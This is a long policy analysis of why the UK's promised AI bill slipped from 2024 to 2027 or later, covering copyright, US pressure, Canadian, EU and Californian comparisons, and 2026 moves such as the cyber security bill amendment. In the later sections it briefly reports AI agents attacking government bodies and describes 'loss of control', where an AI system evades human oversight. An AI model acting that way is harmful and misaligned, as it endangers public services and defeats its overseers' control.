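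In February 2025 three Labour sources said the bill would not come until the summer at the earliest, according to City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*. Ministers were rethinking their approach because the Trump administration opposed regulation, and they didn't want to discourage American technology firms from investing. Lewis Silkin, drawing on a Guardian article, gave the new date as summer 2025 "if at all". A bill in summer 2025 would have met Kyle's public promise and been six months late only against the unofficial Christmas date.

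Another cause of the delay was that the bill apparently hadn't been finished. On 11 February, an MP asked Lord Vallance, the science minister, whether Trump's repeal of Joe Biden's executive order on AI had affected the drafting (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). Vallance replied that "there is no Bill at the moment", only discussions about what it might look like and a consultation still to come. The Tony Blair Institute had written that the government was drafting one, and officials may have had some text that ministers hadn't approved. The change in US policy can't have held up a finished bill if there wasn't one, but it may well explain why nobody was in a hurry to finish it.

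Ministers were also still changing their minds about what the bill was for. In February Vallance said it would be limited to frontier AI. On 29 April he indicated that it would focus on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work (Hersey, 2025, *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist*). Hersey took this to mean that the government was saving the law for more advanced technology than people had assumed. Just over three weeks later Kyle promised MPs something "comprehensive".

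The Guardian reported in June that the bill would be delayed until the next King's Speech, which its sources thought could come in May 2026. This was the first delay that anyone connected with copyright. Copyright may have been slowing the bill since September 2024, when Feryal Clark, then AI minister, said she was bringing forward legislation on it. But Taylor Wessing notes that she later clarified her remarks, saying the government was holding round tables to settle disputes between AI companies and creatives.

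The last delay was to 2027. In December 2025, Liz Kendall said she didn't expect an overarching bill in the next session. Sessions usually last a year, so this in effect ruled one out until about spring 2027. The *December AI policy update* (2025) in Influence, a public relations trade magazine, had "AI bill scrapped" in its headline. In March 2026, officials told the Financial Times that any changes to policy or the law might be delayed until 2027, according to PYMNTS's summary of the story.

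The table counts months from the end of December 2024, the end of June 2025, 13 May 2026 and 1 January 2027. The counts are approximate because two of the four expected dates were vague.

| Expected date | Who gave it, and when | Reason reported | Months lost | Before copyright joined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Christmas 2024 | Press and lawyers, autumn 2024 | None | – | Yes |
| Not before summer 2025 | Three Labour sources, February 2025 | Staying in step with Washington | 6 | Yes |
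| Not before May 2026 | The Guardian's sources, June 2025 | A wider bill, including copyright | 10½ | No, this was the step that added it |
| 2027 | Kendall, December 2025; officials, March 2026 | Kendall preferred specific laws; copyright policy unsettled | At least 7½ | No |

A quarter of the 24 months of delay came before copyright was added to the bill. Most people would blame copyright for the middle slip, which was the longest. The last slip is harder to attribute. If the copyright report caused all of it, copyright accounts for three quarters of the total delay, but Kendall had already turned down a broad bill before that report came out.

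### What the copyright half had to wait for

A combined bill is ready only when both its frontier AI clauses and its copyright clauses are. Adding copyright therefore delays the bill only if the copyright clauses take longer, and the delay is the extra time they take. So the estimate depends as much on how slowly ministers were moving on frontier AI as on the copyright dispute.

A project's critical path is its longest chain of dependent tasks, which sets the earliest possible finish. For copyright, officials had to read the consultation responses, consult the expert groups, and publish the report and impact assessment that the Data Act required. Ministers would then have to choose a policy before they could give the drafters proper instructions. *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament* (Wilkins, 2026) gives the legal deadline for publication as nine months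 from the day the Act passed. The deadline was therefore 18 March 2026, eight weeks before the King's Speech.

Ministers first proposed a twelve-month deadline for the report, which would have fallen five weeks after the King's Speech. The cut to nine months moved the deadline to eight weeks before the speech, making a combined bill in that session much more plausible. Eight weeks was tight but could have been enough, since ministers can introduce a bill months after the speech that lists it.

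The government used the nine months badly. The dates in its progress statement show that the expert groups began meeting only about sixteen weeks before the deadline. In January 2026 ministers admitted that they still had no workable way to deliver either transparency or an opt-out, as Pinsent Masons' *‘Workable’ AI copyright solutions lacking amidst UK policy ‘reset’* reports.

Waiting for the courts didn't help much either. Mayer Brown's *Copyright and generative AI* (2025) mentions a High Court case, due to be decided later that year, that was expected to have major consequences for AI training. The photo agency Getty Images was suing Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial, so the judgment in November 2025 didn't decide whether training a model in Britain without permission infringes copyright.

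To estimate when each bill could have been ready, suppose that ministers had decided in mid-June 2025 to press ahead with the narrow bill, and that for the combined bill they had chosen a copyright policy on the day of the March report. On a quick timetable, they hold no further consultation and drafting takes sixteen weeks. On a more normal timetable, they consult for twelve weeks, reply over the next twelve, and finish the draft in another eight. For the narrow bill, the normal timetable starts in mid-July 2025, to allow a month to write the consultation document.

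| Timetable | Narrow bill ready | Combined bill ready | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | Early October 2025 | Early July 2026 | 9 months |
| Normal | Late February 2026 | Late October 2026 | 8 months |

The difference is almost entirely the time ministers had given themselves to write the copyright report. In practice it might have been smaller, because a narrow bill ready in late February 2026 would have arrived near the end of a session, and ministers might well have held it until May. That would reduce the difference to between five and six months. Adding copyright therefore accounted for roughly five to nine months of the delay, but only if ministers were otherwise going to produce a frontier AI bill.

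The frontier AI rules might not have been ready even without copyright. On 21 July 2025, Vallance told peers that the government was still preparing its consultation on AI legislation (Parallel Parliament, 2025), and the consultation never appeared. If the frontier rules were never going to be ready, adding copyright caused no delay. The dates for the combined bill are also optimistic, because ministers did not choose a copyright policy in March 2026.

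### Could the narrow bill have gone ahead in 2025?

There are decent reasons to think that adding copyright delayed the bill. Kyle told MPs in December 2024 that AI developers would not face stricter conditions on safety testing than under the voluntary code (Hersey, 2024, *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*). A bill based mostly on what companies had already agreed to shouldn't have taken long to draft or upset them much. Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, had understood that the bill was "coming soon" (TechRepublic, *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*). Parliament also had plenty of time left, because the session didn't end until spring 2026.

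Turning a voluntary promise into a legal duty is hard, though. In 2024 companies had promised to act if they could not reduce a severe risk, but such a promise can leave each company to judge what counts as severe. A law has to specify who decides, on what evidence, and what happens if the company disagrees. These were questions for a consultation, which ministers hadn't published.

Ministers also passed up a good opportunity to make the case for a law. In the July 2025 exchange, Viscount Colville said that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 model that March without a safety card, a document explaining how a model has been tested and by whom, despite promising at the Bletchley summit not to do this. Kyle had justified waiting by saying that the voluntary code was working, but one of its biggest signatories had now apparently breached it. Vallance agreed that safety was very important and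 described AISI's work, but didn't say whether the incident strengthened the case for compulsory testing. If a bill had been nearly ready, he would probably have used the example.

Ministers could have introduced a narrow bill in 2025, but by June they could probably have done so only by skipping the consultation they had promised. They might have been able to defend that for a law that imposed nothing new, but it would have been much harder for the superintelligence law Vallance had outlined in April, because nobody had signed a voluntary code on how to legislate for superintelligence.

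### Would peers have added copyright anyway?

They would almost certainly have tried. Even general questions about AI regulation tended to turn to copyright. On 10 February 2025 Viscount Camrose, a Conservative, complained that uncertainty over the AI bill was hurting copyright holders as well as AI labs (Parallel Parliament, 2025). On 29 April the Earl of Clancarty, a crossbencher, asked Vallance whether technology companies would have to be open about the information they held, which he called perhaps the creative industries' "most immediate priority" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Vallance was answering questions on AI legislation, and in the same session he described a law aimed at systems that didn't exist yet.

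It would have been debatable whether an amendment on training data fell within the scope of a narrow bill, and in the Lords the House itself decides such questions. One of the government's better arguments against such an amendment would also have been weaker. Mayer Brown reports that ministers resisted transparency clauses in the data bill because the clauses would overcomplicate the bill and needed separate legislation. That argument works for a bill about digital identity, but it is much less convincing for a bill about AI companies, which many peers would have seen as the separate legislation.

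The data bill is the obvious guide to how long such a fight would have taken. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Data (Use and Access) Bill requiring inquiry into use of copyright works*, peers passed Baroness Kidron's amendment 49B on 12 May 2025, and the Houses agreed on the final text thirty days later, on 11 June. That month was exhausting for ministers, but waiting for the copyright report took nine months.

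The AI bill might have taken longer than the data bill. Peers gave way on the data bill partly because ministers had promised them reports and hinted at a later law. The AI bill would have been that later law, so ministers could hardly have made the same offer again. If the Lords had refused to give in, the Parliament Acts would have let the Commons pass the bill without them after about a year, provided it had started in the Commons. Peers rarely resist for that long. By convention they don't vote down a bill that carries out a manifesto promise, though they can still amend it.

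More likely, ministers would have had to give up something they wanted to keep, such as a reserve power to require transparency, and they may have been unwilling to do so. If they postponed the bill to avoid a fight over copyright, they were avoiding that concession rather than a delay, because the fight would probably have taken less time than the postponement.

### Would fear of losing American investment have stopped any bill?

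On this account adding copyright made no difference, because ministers had lost their nerve in February 2025 and would have found another reason to wait. City AM's report supports this, and so does the timing. That month the UK and the US refused to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit, which China, France, India and Canada signed. British officials said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal properly with national security. At the same summit the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked Europe's "excessive regulation". TechRepublic reports that Onwurah's committee asked Vallance whether such criticism was why the bill had not appeared.

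Vallance never said that it was, but he did tell her committee that ending up with completely bespoke regulation in one country was "pretty pointless". Nearly two years later, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, made a stronger version of the same argument, telling the BBC on 6 December 2026 that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). IBTimes UK's *UK Business Secretary Opposes Calls for New AI Law* (2026) also reports that he opposes a dedicated law for that reason.

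This is good evidence of what Reynolds thought in December 2026, but weaker evidence of what Kyle thought in 2025. Reynolds was serving under a different prime minister and worried about access to models, whereas the Labour sources in February 2025 had talked about investment. The two fears are related because both depend on American companies being able to go elsewhere, but a company that cancels a British data centre can still sell its model to British customers.

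The government's later actions count against the idea that no bill was possible. In October 2026 it tabled a clause for its cyber security bill that would give it broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). A government that was simply too frightened of American companies to regulate them would not have done that. By then, though, Trump had issued his own order on vetting powerful models, so the risk of regulating American companies may have looked smaller than in early 2025.

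The decision to add copyright makes more sense if Kyle didn't expect to have to deliver the bill for a long time. The big American developers had already accepted voluntary testing, but they disliked detailed disclosure of their training data. If his main aim was to avoid annoying them, it was odd to promise a bill that might contain both. There is no direct evidence that he was thinking this way, and he may just have wanted to get the data bill out of the Lords and worry about the rest later.

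Fear of American reactions probably slowed the narrow bill in the first half of 2025. It would also help explain why ministers kept delaying the frontier consultation after June, even though nothing in the copyright dispute prevented them from publishing it. It is much less clear whether that fear would have stopped them altogether.

### Canada, the EU and California

People who warn against combining subjects in one bill usually cite Canada. Its Bill C-27, introduced in June 2022, combined a new privacy law, a tribunal to hear privacy cases, and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, the country's first proposed federal law specifically on AI, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-27 introduced in the House of Commons (first reading)*. The bill was still in committee in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued. That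 ended the session, so the bill lapsed about two and a half years after it was introduced.

Canadian MPs had anticipated the difficulty. In November 2023, seventeen months after the government introduced the bill, the House of Commons debated a motion to split it into separate privacy and AI bills, according to an automated summary by openparliament.ca (2023). That same week, the industry minister wrote to the industry committee, which was studying the bill, about changes to it (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2023).

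AI Governance Tracker's *Timeline* describes Bill C-36, introduced in 2026, as carrying forward C-27's privacy reforms without AIDA. CKOM, a Saskatchewan radio station, reported that the government introduced the bill shortly before the summer break, so MPs couldn't start work on it until 21 September.

AIDA may have caused the privacy law to fail, but the bill died because of a political crisis, and a privacy bill on its own might have got stuck in the same committee. Separating the two subjects afterwards let the privacy reforms return, but it didn't bring back the AI law, because the government no longer wanted it. Britain's narrow bill had much the same problem after December 2025. Canada also got further than Britain, with a published text that people could criticise and amend, and AIDA covered many kinds of AI besides frontier models.

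The EU's AI Act is the best evidence that combining frontier AI rules and copyright in one law can work. The European Commission's April 2021 draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models and no copyright duties for their developers. Negotiators added both. Article 53 of the final Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs, and to publish a summary of their training content. Another article requires developers of the most powerful models to test them and reduce serious risks. The European Parliament added a version of the copyright disclosure duty to its text in spring 2023, negotiators reached a deal that December, and the Act came into force in August 2024.

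The EU had a large advantage because it had already decided, in a 2019 directive, that companies could mine copyrighted works unless the owner opted out. The AI Act required developers to respect that rule and disclose some information about their training data. EU lawmakers didn't have to settle whether the rule was fair, as British ministers would have had to in the combined bill. The hardest arguments in the final weeks of negotiations on the Act were about police use of facial recognition and how strictly to regulate general-purpose models, not copyright.

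The EU's AI Act did not settle the copyright dispute. On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament adopted non-binding recommendations that called for fair payment when generative AI tools use copyrighted material, and for a new licensing market, according to LexBlog. The UK government noted in its March report that the EU's transparency rules were already under review. So the EU combined frontier safety with the easier part of copyright and left payment for later. Britain could have tried something similar, though it would not have satisfied Kidron's supporters.

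California dealt with copyright and frontier AI in separate bills. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law requiring developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether any of it was under copyright. The next day he vetoed SB 1047, a much stricter bill on frontier safety. A year later he signed a milder one, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. If the legislature had combined the two 2024 bills, the veto would have blocked the training-data rules too.

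That makes California the clearest case for separate bills, although its legislators never really had the choice British ministers had to combine AI rules and copyright, because copyright in the US is federal law. They could require disclosure, but they couldn't create or abolish an exception for AI training. California also has a governor who can veto a whole bill, while a British government with a majority can usually save its own bill by conceding a clause.

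The three cases differ in too many ways to show how much time Britain lost, and all three are well known partly because something dramatic happened to them. They fit the idea that a combined bill moves only as fast as its less settled subject. The EU's main copyright rule was already five years old when the Act passed, whereas Canada's minister was still rewriting AIDA in committee. In Britain in June 2025 neither subject was settled, and the frontier AI half had been in trouble for months before anyone added copyright.

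## Are frontier rules and copyright still tied together?

On 18 September 2026 the Guardian reported that ministers under Keir Starmer had explored compulsory testing of frontier models before release, and that the work had lapsed. Compulsory testing was the main idea of the narrow bill. Liz Kendall had turned down a big AI bill in December 2025, and by March 2026 her department was defending voluntary testing, so ministers may have kept considering compulsory testing in private for longer than her public remarks suggested. Whatever stopped the work, a testing law didn't have to wait for a settlement on copyright, because it needed no decision about training data.

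By the time the story appeared, the government had also assigned frontier AI rules and copyright to different departments. That autumn, ministers added a clause on AI to a bill already before Parliament, while copyright policy hardly changed.

### Who took over from DSIT?

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in the summer of 2026, and the government abolished DSIT at about the same time. DSIT had been responsible for both AISI and copyright law, so Peter Kyle could talk about adding copyright to the AI bill without asking another department to write the clauses.

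Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to MPs on 12 October, Narayan (2026) described an AI Taskforce that reports directly to Burnham. Lord Vallance, who spoke for the government on the AI bill when he was science minister, chairs the taskforce. The culture department became the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and its creative industries minister, Ian Murray, is also responsible for online safety. Jonathan Reynolds runs the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

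The departments' responsibilities overlap. The Cabinet Office and the business department jointly published Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), a speech from the same day as the statement. The business department also signed the government's August reply to a petition about training data, which suggests that responsibility for copyright law moved there. If so, Reynolds is involved in both subjects. But a minister who wanted to revive the combined bill would now need the Cabinet Office, the business department and probably the culture department to agree on it.

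On 30 November, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives its purpose as unlocking the opportunities of AI while managing it safely. The committee could consider frontier rules and copyright together, but the announcement doesn't mention copyright.

### Who still wanted an AI bill?

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, called for an AI law on 14 September. Its report makes 20 formal recommendations, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. The committee pointed out that ministers had promised in the July 2024 King's Speech to legislate on the most powerful models. But it wanted a much broader law, because it was mainly worried about people AI already affects, such as job applicants and people the police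 stop.

The committee's bill would sort AI systems by risk. Using AI to plan a party would carry light duties, while a system with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use it. Every company in the supply chain would have to check for such harms, and how thoroughly would depend on its role. An independent regulator could take systems off the market. The bill would also implement the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the UK has signed but not ratified.

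The committee would ban some uses of AI, including software that infers people's emotions. It would also ban developing or supplying very powerful systems, such as artificial general intelligence, that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including by escaping human control. That is far stricter than the narrow bill, which would have made companies submit to tests. It also depends on the same unsolved problem of how to decide which systems carry that risk, and on what evidence. The committee would leave the exact list of banned practices to a public consultation.

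The committee also wanted transparency duties across the life of an AI system. The duty that Rijo describes in most detail would make organisations tell people when and why they are using AI. This is different from telling a novelist that a developer has copied her books. But a general AI bill that already included transparency duties would give Baroness Kidron or an ally an easy place to add a duty to disclose training data. Of the proposals made in autumn 2026, the committee's is the most likely to bring copyright and frontier rules back together.

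The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took a different approach in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, none of which is about copyright. They include the government's lack of legal power to get access to models, and the absence of compulsory incident reports, any power to halt a model's deployment, and protection for whistleblowers.

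That omission is a little surprising, because the committee scrutinises the department that answered the petition on training data. The report is the first in a series, so copyright may come later. But the committee didn't want a single law to cover everything. It thought targeted legislation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention might all be necessary. It asked ministers for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would work together. Seven of its eleven members are Labour MPs, including the chair, Liam Byrne, so the pressure on Burnham came partly from his own party.

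*An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that peers had meanwhile called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. Breese describes reports that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. The reported attacks added urgency and strengthened the case for rules on what models can do, but they had no bearing on whether a developer should pay for the songs in its training data.

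OpenAI also called for binding rules on the few largest developers. That is close to Labour's manifesto promise, and it makes it less likely that every big AI company would have fought a narrow bill. But OpenAI also wanted a broad copyright exception, so adding a strict transparency duty to the bill might have lost ministers its support. Even without that duty, OpenAI could have backed binding rules in principle and still opposed a particular clause.

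### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Ministers found a faster way to legislate on AI in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which they had started for other reasons. The bill toughens the security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. It also brings data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT under those rules, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A bill normally dies if it hasn't passed by the end of a session, but Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) notes that ministers carried this one over into the session that began in May 2026.

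On 12 October Narayan told MPs that the government was considering how to strengthen the bill against attacks that use AI and against "loss of control", where an AI system evades human oversight. His examples included reporting near misses and learning from incidents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes him promising to "legislate wherever necessary". The government tabled an amendment on 19 October.

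Descriptions of the amendment differ considerably. It sounds modest in Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, which says it would let the government find out how AI-related security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Ministers would set out the details in secondary legislation, meaning regulations made under an Act, and would consult industry on them. Smith, a critic writing in UnHerd, thought the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require developers to test their models, and impose sanctions on those that didn't comply.

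Both accounts could be right, since one is mostly about the amendment's purpose and the other is about how far its powers might extend. According to Smith, if a British energy company uses an AI model, or builds on an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), the model and its developer could both count as part of a critical supplier's service. Ministers could then regulate a foreign developer because a British company depends on its model.

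This route also limits the power, which probably wouldn't cover a model that no essential service relied on. That may not exclude many of the leading models, because hospitals and data centres are likely to use the same ones as everyone else. Timing is a more important limit. The power seems to depend on a service using the model, which usually happens after release, whereas the law that Starmer's ministers explored would have required tests before release. An amendment of this kind also wouldn't put AISI on a statutory footing.

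Smith also worried that peers would have little time to examine the clause, because the government had tabled it at the last stage for substantial amendments. She expected Monday 26 October to be their only real chance. Her complaint is partly justified, given how much the government left to later regulations. But there was at least one more opportunity to change the bill, which had not yet become law at the end of November. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office was still promising to pass it, and announced another amendment that would commit the government to reviewing whether the new rules should cover its own services.

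In 2025, during the argument over the data bill, Chris Bryant and Kyle rejected a reserve power to make rules on copyright transparency, partly because Parliament can't amend regulations. In October 2026 the government proposed a similar approach to AI security, passing a clause first and settling the details afterwards. Attacks on essential services are more urgent than disclosure of training data, which may justify the difference, but the earlier objections evidently weren't based on a fixed principle.

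The amendment shows that ministers could act on AI without first settling copyright. Dividing the subjects between departments probably did not cause this. The cyber bill was already in the Lords, the agent incidents gave ministers a reason to hurry, and they could have tabled the same clause under DSIT. But leaving copyright out did spare them a long argument. Peers had much less chance of reopening the previous year's dispute over copyright, because a duty to list the novels in a training set would be hard to fit within the scope of a bill on the security of essential services.

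### Why Burnham and Reynolds didn't want a testing law

Burnham wanted international agreement first. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons select committees, that AI was approaching a point where it could improve itself without human direction. He proposed four "guardrails": people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts must be able to check that developers are managing those risks; and the public must be confident that AI is a force for good. The second guardrail concerned openness about risks, not training data.

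He planned to pursue these through the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, aiming to agree a "Manchester Compact". AISI was to publish details of possible standards before the G20's next meeting in Miami. This would give AISI an international role, though not the legal independence Labour had promised it in 2024. The government also committed another £500 million to testing frontier AI, using AI in cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

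Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Burnham kept open the option of introducing domestic protections before the international talks finished. That is much weaker than a commitment to introduce them. If a testing law has to wait for the compact, it will not be in place for most of 2027.

On Saturday 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, called on developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before release. She wanted this to become an established requirement, like safety assessments of aircraft and medicines. By her estimate, the world spends more than £2 trillion a year on AI, while AISI receives £80 million. Reynolds took a different view on Sunday, telling the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty.

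Metreweli's and Reynolds's positions are closer than they sound. Metreweli was addressing developers, and a strong industry norm could meet her request without an Act of Parliament. Reynolds rejected a British law, but not testing itself. He says in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) that it is "not as easy" as passing a law and making the risks disappear. That is true, but hardly any supporters of a testing law claim it would do that.

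His main argument was that frontier developers, most of which are in the United States or China, could withhold their models from British customers if they disliked a British rule. Britain would then lack the most advanced tools for defending its own networks. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) also cites a Guardian report that officials feared creating a regulator could end AISI's early access to American models.

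Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that gives some evidence of how large the first risk is. It found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, which has an AI Act. The difference of about four releases in every hundred is a real drawback, and even a short delay could matter to a hospital trying to fix a newly discovered flaw. But it is much less serious than losing access to frontier models altogether. The comparison is rough, because it counts minor and major releases alike and the EU differs from Britain in more than its AI Act.

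The officials' worry about AISI is harder to dismiss. Narayan told MPs in October that the government had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government to retain AISI's pre-release access to the most powerful models, which suggests that this access was not secure. AISI was by then testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but only because it had reached an understanding with their developers.

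The same facts could support the opposite conclusion, because a legal right to access looks more valuable if access depends on goodwill that takes weeks of diplomacy to maintain. The business committee made this argument when it warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. His committee had accepted that most leading developers are outside the UK's jurisdiction, but those that sell to British customers have that business to lose.

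The strength of that bargaining position depends on how much a company values the British market and whether it thinks other countries would copy the British rule. The government has published no estimate of either. Reynolds also argued that proposing rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. He overstates his case, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and every large American developer sells to British businesses.

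His position is also in some tension with the October amendment. If Smith has read the amendment correctly, the government was asking for power to make developers test some models while the business secretary opposed a legal duty to test. The two positions are compatible, because ministers could choose when to use the power, whereas a general duty would apply to every frontier model before release. But if compulsory tests were likely to make American companies leave, the amendment would carry some of the same risk.

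### Copyright after the King's Speech

The government's reply to Phelan's petition, on 27 August 2026, is its clearest statement of copyright policy since the King's Speech. The petition asked for a legal duty on developers to disclose the copyrighted works they used, in enough detail for creators to identify their own. It had passed the 10,000 signatures that oblige the government to respond, though it needed 100,000 for MPs to consider debating it.

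The business department did not reject the idea. It said it was looking at what information creators would find useful, what developers could reasonably provide, and how transparency could help with licensing and enforcement. These are sensible questions, but Kidron and ministers had already argued about them in the spring of 2025. The department also said the work would show "whether there is an appropriate role for government", including whether to adopt a duty like the one in the petition.

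That wording continued the retreat on transparency. Between January and March, legislation had gone from a commitment to a possibility, and by August the government was asking whether it should be involved at all. Creators who followed these statements would reasonably have concluded that a law was becoming less likely. However, the department did accept that transparency helps creators assert their rights, and a government can want better evidence without backing away from a policy.

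The department also repeated that it would change copyright law only if it was confident that the changes were workable and would support the creative industries, the AI sector and the wider economy. Few changes could meet that test, because licence fees are income for the creative industries and a cost to AI developers. A strict reading of the test would keep the existing law in place whenever the two industries disagree.

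Caroline Dinenage wrote to Murray on 13 October to ask who was now responsible for AI and copyright. She asked five more questions and set a deadline of 30 October. She mentioned that the culture department had said it would "work with other departments" on the subject, which is how a department usually describes something it doesn't lead. That fits with the business department having signed the petition reply. But several weeks after that reply, Dinenage, who chairs the committee that follows the issue most closely, still couldn't tell who was in charge of it.

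Her other questions show how far the follow-up work promised in March had slipped:

| Promised work | Expected | What Dinenage asked in October |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation on digital replicas | Summer 2026 | When would it start? |
| Taskforce on labelling AI-generated content | Interim report in autumn 2026 | Had ministers made progress in setting it up, and was the report still due? |
| Review of how creators can control their work online, including transparency | No date given | When would ministers publish it? |

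The late consultation on digital replicas is the most telling of these. The subject was supposed to be one of the easier ones, because a law against imitating a singer's voice without permission doesn't require ministers to decide whether developers may train on her recordings. Handling it separately from the main copyright dispute could have sped it up, yet the summer passed without a consultation. The abolition of DSIT may explain part of the delay, since officials were changing departments when they were meant to launch the consultation.

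Dinenage also asked what ministers were doing about collective licensing, particularly for smaller creators, and how they would ensure the government's AI strategy considered copyright. She wanted someone to represent the creative industries in the AI discussions, not a combined bill. This was a weaker link between AI rules and copyright than Kyle had offered in June 2025. There was no AI bill when Dinenage raised these questions, so the people with most reason to want the two subjects reunited were asking for the strategy to cover copyright instead.

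### What still connected the two subjects?

Narayan made 2026's most direct connection between frontier rules and copyright, and he used it as a reason not to legislate. At Labour's conference in the autumn, he said the UK had already in effect banned superintelligence. He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that existing copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the UK using the transformer, the design behind most such models. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

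This is a poor substitute for a frontier law. According to Breese, John Buyers, an AI partner at the law firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the position. Training is lawful if the developer owns the material or has a licence for it, so the obstacle is that rights to so much data are difficult and expensive to get. A developer that trains without permission can be sued by the copyright owners, but it probably hasn't committed a crime.

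Copyright law also takes no account of how dangerous a model is. A developer that had paid for all its training material could build a system capable of serious cyber attacks without infringing copyright. And British copyright law mostly doesn't apply to copies made abroad, where developers train their frontier models, even though British hospitals and banks can use the finished product. The agents that attacked foreign governments came from American laboratories, so a British restriction on training would not have stopped them.

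If Narayan meant the argument seriously, granting the copyright exception OpenAI wanted would strengthen the case for the frontier bill he was resisting, because it would remove part of what he called a ban. He doesn't appear to have drawn that conclusion, and his tone on legislation had changed by 12 October. His remark is better evidence of how ministers were defending the lack of a bill than of a settled policy of keeping the two subjects linked.

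By early December no minister was proposing to reunite frontier AI rules and copyright in one bill. Lord Holmes's bill would cover both, but it has never had government support. The human rights committee's bill could attract copyright amendments if ministers adopted it, but they showed little sign of doing so. Burnham's compact was an agreement about safety, and the cyber bill's subject was too far from copyright for a transparency duty to be added easily.

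Separating the two issues had slightly helped frontier AI rules but had not helped copyright. Ministers had a clause before Parliament on AI in essential services, but they were no closer to requiring tests of every frontier model or giving AISI a permanent legal basis. On copyright, they had neither a draft nor a preferred option. Being attached to the AI bill had given creators one advantage, a law described by ministers that might include them, and they had now lost it.

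Timing was a problem for both subjects. If the next session of Parliament begins in May 2027, departments would normally have bid for places in it during July or August 2026, just as the government was reorganising them. A late bid is possible, and Burnham could make room for a bill he cared about. Going from consultation to finished draft normally takes about 32 weeks, so a copyright consultation that opened in early January 2027 would produce a bill in mid-August. That would be after the next King's Speech, but ministers could still introduce the bill later in the same session. A frontier testing bill could follow the same timetable without waiting for the copyright consultation, if Burnham decided not to wait for the G20.
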